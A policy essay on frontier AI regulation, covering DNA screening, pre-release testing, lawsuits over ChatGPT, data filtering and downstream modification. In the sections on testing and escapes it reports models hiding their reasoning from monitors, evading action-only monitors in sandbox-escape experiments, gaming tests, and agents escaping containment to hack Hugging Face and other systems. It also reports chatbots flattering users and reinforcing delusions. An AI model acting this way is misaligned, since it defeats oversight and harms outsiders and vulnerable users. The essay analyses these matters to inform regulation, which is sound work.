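### Screening orders for DNA

A software fix can protect every computer that installs it, but the human body has no equivalent. One defence against biological weapons is to screen DNA orders, as Anderljung and colleagues called for. A supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and can investigate the customer before filling an order that matches.

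Screening DNA orders does not require control over any AI model. An attacker might get instructions from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, but may still have to buy the DNA. Screening can therefore keep working after a model has spread, and it also covers attackers who never used AI.

Gaps in coverage weaken the screening of DNA orders, because an attacker needs just one supplier that does not screen. Screening also becomes harder if models learn to design dangerous sequences that do not resemble known ones. Toner uses the screening rules in President Biden's revoked executive order as an example of what governments should expand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA screening as an example of a resilience measure and describes resilience efforts in general as uneven and largely untested. Toner also suggests measures that would help even if a dangerous order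 got through, such as antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better monitoring for outbreaks.

### Harms that favour the attacker

Early warning is not much use if the defence takes far longer to build than the capability takes to spread. Suppose the ability to design a new pathogen will be common in one year, but developing and distributing a broad vaccine will take five. The vaccine would arrive four years after the capability became common, and delaying the model's release by six months would barely narrow that gap.

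Supporters of strict frontier controls can fairly say that the only good protection in such a case is to keep the capability from spreading. But the controls would have to hold for five years, in other countries too, while the capability became cheaper every year. Even someone who trusts the controls therefore has good reason to start on the vaccine now. The disagreement depends largely on how long controls can hold and how long defences take to build, and both vary between threats.

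Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving society no time to prepare. Very fast progress could also create several threats at once. Toner does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has often adapted to dangerous tools but never to machines more capable than itself. Such a system could also cause harm from inside the company that built it, before anyone else had the capability.

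### Defenders who do not use the time

Another objection is that people may waste the time they get to prepare, as Glasswing's unrepaired flaws illustrate. A volunteer who spends a weekend fixing a software library can protect millions of strangers and usually earns nothing for it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) cites the argument that each company or agency tends to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are so widely spread. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that governments underinvest too.

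This is a good argument for public money and for legal duties on operators of critical systems. It is a weaker argument for relying on restrictions, which also achieve little if nobody uses the time they provide. The delays are in fixing flaws and distributing the fixes, and Anthropic has said that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to those two steps (*Expanding Project Glasswing*).

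Restricting Mythos Preview gave Mozilla and others time to fix hundreds of flaws before an open-weight model of similar ability was available. Some commentators thought the restriction was already pointless. Uren (2026) made this argument in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. That month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. GLM-5.3 soon showed that Uren was right about the spread of such capabilities.

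### Why preparation needs early information

Defenders can't prepare for a capability they don't know about. The first step in Bernardi and colleagues' cycle is to identify and forecast risks, and the earliest evidence is usually inside the company building the model. Toner would lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying the spread of new capabilities and by improving forecasts of what is coming. She praises developers for running trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons, and thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

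Anthropic ran Glasswing voluntarily. It could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or kept quiet and used it privately. A government that wants a buffer every time would have to require developers to test for certain capabilities and report what they find. It might also require a short delay before release while it alerts hospitals, power companies and software maintainers. These are frontier rules, but they can be lighter than licensing because the developer has to give a warning, not prove that its model is safe.

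Such rules would also handle small developers fairly well, which are a problem for every threshold based on size. If small developers usually follow the leaders by several months, a government can learn what they will soon be able to do by watching the leaders, without having to find every small developer. This fails if a small or foreign developer reaches a dangerous capability first.

The rules would need to cover internal deployment. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months starts when a closed model is released, but its developer may have known what it can do for some time before that. If the developer had to report a dangerous capability as soon as it found one, defenders could also use some of that time.

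## Which harms early rules can reach

Frontier AI rules that apply before release can only address harms that someone can detect by then, and they work best on harms the developer can prevent.

A developer may be able to predict a harm before release but not prevent it, or the reverse. It can measure how well a new model drafts contracts, which gives some idea of how much of paralegals' work is at risk, but it can't protect their jobs without making the model worse at contracts. It could retrain a chatbot that gradually deepens a teenager's delusions, but short tests before release may not reveal the problem.

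| Harm | Can tests find it before release? | Can the developer prevent it? | What early rules can do | What must carry the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Partly: experts can measure the help a model gives, but not what every attacker could do with it | Mostly, while the model stays on its servers | Require tests, safeguards and protection from theft; restrict the release of weights | DNA screening, outbreak monitoring, criminal law |
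| Cyberattack | Mostly: testers can let the model attack practice networks | Only partly, because defenders need the same skills | Require early warning and staged access | Software repairs, secure networks, policing |
| Loss of control | Unreliably: a model may behave better during tests | Partly, through containment and monitoring | Apply these duties from the first internal use | Defences at other organisations, emergency powers, liability |
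| Discrimination in hiring | Only in part: much depends on the employer's instructions and applicants | Only in part | Make developers disclose known biases | Employment law, audits of the employer's own system |
| Harm to vulnerable chatbot users | Single bad answers, yes; the effects of months of conversation, rarely | Often, once it knows of the problem | Little, unless lawmakers extend them beyond severe risks | Consumer protection, child-safety rules, liability |
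| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | On its own servers, but not on copies of an open-weight model | Little, because the tools need not be frontier models | Criminal law, duties on platforms to remove images |
| Job loss | Tests show which tasks a model can do, not whom employers will dismiss | Not without making the model less useful | Give governments earlier notice | Unemployment insurance, retraining, labour and tax law |
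| Dangerous narrow models | Usually, since the maker knows what the model is for | Yes, if it wants to | Usually nothing, because the models fall outside the definition | Targeted laws, controls on materials, liability |

Frontier rules are best suited to stopping models from helping with weapons. Only a few developers control the most capable models, and very few customers lose anything when a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Hacking is harder to address because a request to find the flaw in a program looks the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or a criminal. Against hacking, early rules can probably do more by giving defenders the ability to find flaws first, as Project Glasswing did, than by making models refuse.

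Discrimination in hiring often begins after the developer has finished its work. Suppose a developer finds that its model rates equally qualified men and women alike, but an employer then tells the model to mark down applicants with career gaps. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 30 men and 18 women get interviews. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and under a long-standing American rule of thumb, anything below 80% is a sign of possible discrimination. The developer's test was accurate, but it couldn't have revealed a bias that came from the employer's instruction. The employer can find that bias by comparing its interview rates for men and women. Wang and colleagues note that lawmakers from the European Union to New York City have called for independent audits of such systems.

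Testers can easily check before release whether an image model will make sexual deepfakes by asking it for a nude picture of a real person. The developer can make the model refuse, or remove sexual images from its training data. But someone who wants such a picture can use an older open-weight model that was never near the frontier. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 instead makes it a crime to publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks.

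Narrow models could be just as dangerous as general ones and still fall outside frontier rules. Toner and Fist gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and said that more advanced models of this kind could pose serious risks. They left open how the law should handle such models. One option would be a rule for models trained on certain data about pathogens, however little computing power the training used.

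### What counts of risks can tell a regulator

A database from MIT gives a rough idea of when people expect AI to cause harm. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected documents that classify AI risks and extracted every risk listed in them. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers labelled each risk by whether people or AI systems cause it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

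Of the 1,480 risks with enough information to label in this way, 13% occur before deployment, 62% occur after it, and 25% occur in both periods or have no clear timing.

The labels record when a harm occurs, not when someone could have prevented it, so the share of harms labelled as occurring before deployment, about an eighth, doesn't measure how much of the problem early rules can reach. An attack with a biological weapon happens after the model's release, but the developer might have prevented it months earlier by testing the model and adding safeguards. Conversely, tests for release cannot prevent some harms that occur during development.

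The counts also don't measure how bad each risk is. A type of harm takes up more of the database if more authors write about it or if they divide it more finely. Suppose a list has 100 risks. Ninety-nine of them each cause $10 million of damage a year, and the last has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion. The expected damage is $990 million a year from the first 99 and $50 billion from the last, so the last risk accounts for about 98% of the total.

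Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how severe or likely each risk is. They did not have two people code every risk independently, and nobody has yet checked whether outsiders would apply the labels in the same way. Their division of risks into those before and after deployment is a simplification, because companies keep retraining and updating models already in use. They worry that too much attention to risks after deployment could lead people to overlook threats from development itself.

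A related project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, covers laws and policies instead of risks. It uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 documents, including by stage of an AI system's life. The six stages run from planning and design through data collection, model building and testing to deployment and operation. The project found that the documents mention risks most often at the deployment and operation stages. Risks specific to frontier AI tend to receive little attention or to appear at only a few stages.

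This only weakly supports the complaint that lawmakers concentrate on the later stages. Most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals that never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the language model sometimes marks a document as covering a risk when the document only uses general governance language. Researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers at the start of the project, but on only six documents.

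*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scored 684 of the federal documents on each risk, with 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention, and 3 for a detailed description of measures against it. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored a 3. Health care and finance received relatively little attention, although both had rated as highly vulnerable in a survey of 272 experts.

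Low scores do not mean that hospitals and banks lack rules, because the archive behind the study generally leaves out laws that apply to everyone, such as a ban on discrimination that covers an employer whether or not it uses software. Hung and colleagues therefore say their scores measure attention rather than how well the law works. A legislature that wrote a new AI law wherever the scores were low could easily duplicate protections that people already have.

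### What a test before release can establish

A regulator learns more from a test when the model does something dangerous than when it doesn't. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into similar networks. If it fails, the testers may have used poor prompts, or the model may do better once someone gives it other tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in them, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability.

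Tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons also have to account for the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet.

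The AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks. About 5.2% of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or roughly four people against five. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances.

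The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work. It is much weaker evidence about a trained biologist, or a group with more time and a strong motive. It also took months, and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Requiring such a trial before every release would delay each model considerably, but a regulator would learn less from quicker tests, such as written questions about laboratory methods, about what people could do with the model's answers. A reasonable compromise might be to use quick tests for every model and run a full trial only when those tests show a large improvement.

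Loss of control is a different problem because testers need to know what a model will try to do as well as what it can do. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI system can check it for signs of a harmful plan. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When asked, they can also control what their reasoning shows better than earlier models could.

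AISI also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely. Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were told to escape, the experiment measured their ability to do it, not how often they would try on their own. The result still matters for regulation because AISI concludes that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. A safety standard that relies on developers finding nothing suspicious in that reasoning will become less reliable as models improve.

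### The states' suits over ChatGPT

OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits over harms that frontier rules barely cover. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue the company. The state accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September.

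On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, all Republicans except Arizona's, each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say the chatbot then abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, the authorities or friends (BNN Bloomberg, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026).

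The states have not yet proved any of this. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many competitors lack, such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry instead of one company.

A frontier law would probably not have prevented these alleged harms. California's SB 1047, for example, was meant to prevent harm on a much larger scale than one person's suicide after months of conversation, and a test for help with biological weapons would not reveal the risk of such a suicide.

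Lawmakers could extend early testing to cover some of these harms. A chatbot's agreeable manner comes largely from its training, so correcting it there would protect every user at once. Testers could simulate a user who is depressed or losing touch with reality, and continue the conversation for hundreds of messages. But such tests will miss some problems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and could encourage impulsive decisions. The update had done well in the company's usual tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. Protecting vulnerable users therefore requires monitoring after release as well as testing beforehand.

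The attorneys general rely on existing consumer protection law, which does not depend on how much computing a model used. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. A weakness of this approach is that a company might respond to a deception claim by adding clearer warnings and leaving the product mostly unchanged. But Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders to change how ChatGPT operates, along with penalties and damages.

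Similar suits have forced changes at social media companies. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. But 42 attorneys general began suing Meta in 2023, so children waited about three years for those protections.

Some of the states also want the courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. That would amount to a frontier rule, and it would be strict because there is no agreed way to show alignment. A judge in a consumer protection case would be poorly equipped to decide whether OpenAI had shown it.

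### Agents that escaped during testing

A company can also harm outsiders with a model it has not released. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share models.

The fullest account is the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. It describes an attack lasting about two and a half days, in which hundreds of AI agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment reached the public internet and worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

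The complaint alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and tests models, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It also describes later discoveries, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and another incident in which agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents.

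The figure of 80, like the counts of risks, does not measure how serious the incidents were. Some may have been trivial. To find out, an investigator would need the details that California says OpenAI has withheld.

Other companies have had similar problems. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which agents allegedly acted without human control. One allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a third got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Agents can do such things before or after a model's release, so the list does not measure how often testing goes wrong.

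Testing caused the attack on Hugging Face, which is awkward for supporters of mandatory testing. Removing a model's safeguards for a test can be sensible, since an attacker might remove them too and the developer needs to know what the model could then do. But a model without safeguards needs stronger containment than one that customers already use. A law that requires dangerous-capability evaluations should also specify how developers must isolate the models, who must watch them, and how quickly developers must report an escape.

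A licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Most use-based rules would also have come too late, because no customer was using the models. Frontier rules that begin during development could have applied, as could entity-based rules, which cover a company's internal activities. Resilience mattered too, since it was the victim that noticed the attack.

Liability also works better in this case than in a pandemic, because the victim could identify the company responsible and the company could pay. California is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not mention AI. The incident also resembles the near misses for which Weil would award punitive damages.

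Some officials wanted to stop the dangerous tests without waiting for a trial. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Altman, describing an imminent risk. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop all tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A frontier regulator could have ordered such a pause and employed people able to judge when the tests were safe to resume.

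### Faster research inside the company

Internal deployment can increase risk even if no model escapes. If a company's models help it build better models sooner, governments and defenders have less time to respond to each new capability. Outsiders usually can't see how much this happens, but Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, unusual access in 2026.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on computing, staff numbers and the performance of released and unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

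METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analysis choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

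Even the central estimate would matter for the timing of rules. Under ARI's proposal for quarterly reports on automated research, each report would cover nearly six months of progress at the old rate. If competitors sped up as much as Anthropic has, they would match a new capability sooner, so a fixed delay before release would give defenders less protection.

METR's access had limits that a public regulator might not accept. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and did remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from government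 examiners bound to secrecy.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with part of the company's assessment, because it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. When a threshold leaves this much room for judgement, someone other than the developer should help decide whether a model has crossed it. METR could make this judgement only because Anthropic gave it access, whereas a frontier law could give examiners the same access to every large developer.

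## Whether early safety work lasts in products built on a model

Anderljung and colleagues hoped that acting early would have many benefits downstream. That depends on how much of the original developer's safety work lasts in the products that other companies build with the model, often after changing it. Early work could help in four ways, and each would need different evidence.

| How early work could help | What would be good evidence |
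|---|---|
| A flaw that the developer removes before release never reaches any product | Products built on the corrected model lack the flaw, even after further training |
| One repair to the model reaches every product that uses it | Errors fall in many different products soon after the repair |
| Documentation helps application builders assess their own risks | Builders who have the documents find more faults than builders who don't |
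| Small companies avoid repeating costly tests | The developer's results still hold for the modified model, and small companies spend less |

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers leave dangerous material out of a model's training data and then test whether the model still lacks that knowledge later.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers usually try to make a model safe after pre-training, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, and that further training can often recover it within a few hundred updates to the model's weights. They tried filtering the training data instead, so that the model was never trained on the dangerous material.

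Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the full version of their filter, a program searched every document for technical terms linked to dangerous biology. It passed any document with at least two of these terms to a second program, trained on expert-labelled examples, which decided whether to discard it. The second program needed about 0.8% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version of the filter discarded every document that the word search caught, about 8% of the total.

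The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored the models without showing them the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in this harder form of the test.

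Tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no overall loss from filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of those tests because both overlap with the material they were trying to remove. A company building a product for infectious-disease doctors would still need to check whether filtering had weakened the model's knowledge of those subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pre-training.

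A gentler test is more relevant to ordinary products. The researchers trained the filtered models further on Wikipedia articles, much as a company might train a model on its own documents, and the dangerous knowledge did not return. In the same test, circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working. The filtering result is good evidence that a developer can keep a body of knowledge out of later products if nobody tries to restore it.

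Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing text at run time. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Many products supply such text by searching the web or a company's files. Circuit breaking helped here, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. The researchers note that a person with a search tool could read the same information directly, which limits how much the model adds. This is less reassuring when a task requires combining many papers than when it requires a single fact.

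### What it takes to put the knowledge back

Other researchers have tried the idea with smaller models and different subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and compared deleting whole documents with deleting single tokens. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also removed medicine, but added regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins.

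Some of these experiments compare filtering with unlearning, which means trying to erase knowledge from a finished model.

| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Further training needed to undo the filter |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | The filter resisted up to about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens, against 13 million after unlearning |
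| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times as much as after unlearning for whole documents, 13 times for single tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens after filtering alone, 2.1 million with the added steps |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Less than $80 of computing |

These figures can't be used as a ranking because O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions, while the other results mostly measure how well a model predicts text or protein sequences. A model might learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer medical questions. The experiments are more consistent in showing that filtering lasts longer than unlearning.

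The protection looks weak judged by computing costs alone. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be the bigger obstacle. The collection of research data and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering should therefore hinder an amateur much more than a well-funded group with its own experts. It gives less protection for protein models, because most of the relevant data is public. Frontier rules also usually leave out narrow models like these.

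Filtering may work better in larger models. After Rathi and Radford deleted single tokens from the training data, their largest model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. Deleting whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the compute. Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering had more effect on larger models and was harder to undo in them. But all these models are far smaller than frontier models, so the trend may not continue to that scale.

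*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic on filtering weapons information out of a model's training data. Filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, without harming its useful abilities. If an unfiltered model scored 55% on a test where guessing scores 25%, a reduction of that size would lower its score to 45%. That reduction is worth having, but a regulator could not assume that the filtered model lacks harmful knowledge.

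Filters also make mistakes. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, so the developer would also lose the 56% that are harmless. Shilov and colleagues' own method steers dangerous knowledge into one part of the model, which the developer then deletes. Wrongly labelled documents affected this method less than filtering, but it slowed general training by about 6%. Anthropic warns that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

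### Why behaviour is harder to fix than knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training data, but not against tendencies such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

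A model may even need some bad examples to learn what to avoid. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different schedules. One model was trained only on safe text. Others were also trained on examples of refusals and on harmful text rewritten to explain the danger. Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary use. The safest were first given the additional material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining.

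Further training can quickly undo the benefit of removing unsafe images from an image model's training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on collections of about eight million images that differed in how many unsafe images they contained. They then gave each version 10,000 requests, 90% of them designed to produce unsafe pictures. The version trained on 1.2% unsafe images produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, and the version trained on none still did so 16.6% of the time, perhaps because a model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. Further training on entirely safe photographs raised the rate for the version trained without unsafe images by 8.7 percentage points, about twice the reduction from removing them. Harmless requests led to unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time in every case, so most customers would never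 have noticed the difference.

Language models vary greatly in how well their safety training survives further training. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on the same set of harmless instructions caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe one in Qwen2.5. An application builder with good intentions can therefore weaken a safeguard without knowing it.

A law that required developers to filter training data would therefore make more sense for weapons knowledge than for the harms in the states' suits against OpenAI, because a chatbot can flatter a deluded user without any rare facts.

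### Flaws that many products share

A flaw that the upstream developer misses can spread as widely as a safeguard can. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the concern that institutions using the same model will all make the same errors, and so lose the benefit of having several decision-makers.

Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people apply to three employers, and each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the three programs make unrelated mistakes, on average only one applicant will be rejected by all three employers. If the programs share a model and make identical mistakes, 100 applicants will be rejected by all three, even though the total number of wrongful rejections is still 300.

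*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the research on this problem. In 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would. Work published in 2022 measured how far systems with shared components exclude the same people, and supported the idea that sharing makes this worse. However, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out of a whole field.

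Real products probably fall between the two cases in the example. Companies add their own data, instructions and human checks, so their mistakes will differ somewhat even when the model is the same. The language models tested for emergency triage differed widely in how they treated frequent visitors, which suggests that part of that flaw comes from the model. A developer that corrected it before release might help many hospitals at once. But each software company's changes could bring the flaw back, so researchers would have to compare several finished triage tools built on the corrected and uncorrected versions of one model to confirm that the correction lasts.

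### What application builders can take from the developer

Documentation could help builders catch such problems themselves. Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers often know little about how the original model was made, so they struggle to notice risks they have introduced. The FDA's advisers had a similar worry about medical device makers. Neither source shows that builders would use the information well if they had it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of builders the same model, giving only one group detailed documentation, and counting the faults each group finds.

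The filtering experiments suggest that the documents should describe what the developer removed from the training data. A health-software company, for example, would want to know whether virology was removed and how much ordinary medical knowledge went with it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. OpenAI, for instance, said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Developers also differ in what they filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters aimed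 at individual harms for later.

Sharing test results would give small companies knowledge more than it would save them money, since few of them could run something like the laboratory trial with 153 novices. If such a trial cost $1 million and 200 companies built products on the model, one shared trial would save $199 million only if every company would otherwise have run its own, and most would not have.

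A builder can rely on a shared result only if it still holds after the builder's own changes. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that a model found to lack certain knowledge may still lack it after ordinary fine-tuning, but the results for Qwen2.5 suggest that a model found to refuse harmful requests may stop refusing them. A small company could therefore reasonably rely on the developer's expensive tests for weapons knowledge, but repeat the cheap tests of refusals after each round of fine-tuning. It would still have to test how well its product does its job, which the developer never measured.

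### Who answers for a modified model

Besides changing a model's tone or specialist vocabulary, some downstream developers make it more capable or weaken its safeguards, deliberately or by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most improvements made after training raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. They found surprisingly few verified cases of real harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

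Williams and colleagues consider three ways for governments to respond. The first is to regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them register, test the modified model and report incidents. A regulator could then act against whoever made a dangerous change. But there are very many downstream developers, and small ones might give up or ignore the rules. Some would also lack the access needed to find and fix the problem.

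Governments could instead require upstream developers to limit risky modifications. An upstream developer would have to test how changes might make its model more dangerous and leave a safety margin for likely changes. It could check customers before letting them fine-tune the model, monitor what they do, limit how much they can change, and cut off those who break the rules. It would also have to tell customers about the model's abilities and limitations.

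The lightest option is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law applies. This avoids a large new set of rules and can deal with unforeseen dangers. But companies can ignore guidance, and an injured person may struggle to prove which developer was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend at least publishing guidance, and imposing duties on upstream developers as soon as a government regulates them at all. Upstream developers are few and have more money and expertise than downstream companies, and many say they already do some of this work. A legal duty would extend it to all of them without bringing thousands of small companies under the law. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that upstream developers might forbid useful changes or watch their customers too closely, and that they cannot predict every dangerous modification. A company could also move risky fine-tuning to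 a subsidiary that the law doesn't cover.

Direct duties on downstream developers would come later, if monitoring showed that modified models were still causing enough harm. They would apply only to changes to models already under regulation. A downstream developer would be covered if it had knowingly weakened safeguards in a significant way, or had other reasons to think it had created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer. It would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control. (The EU's AI Act already allows for a modified model to count as a new one, though its AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be covered.)

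It is sensible to wait for evidence of harm when the risk is bad advice, but not when it is a pandemic. For weapons risks, it would be safer to let convincing test results trigger the direct duties.

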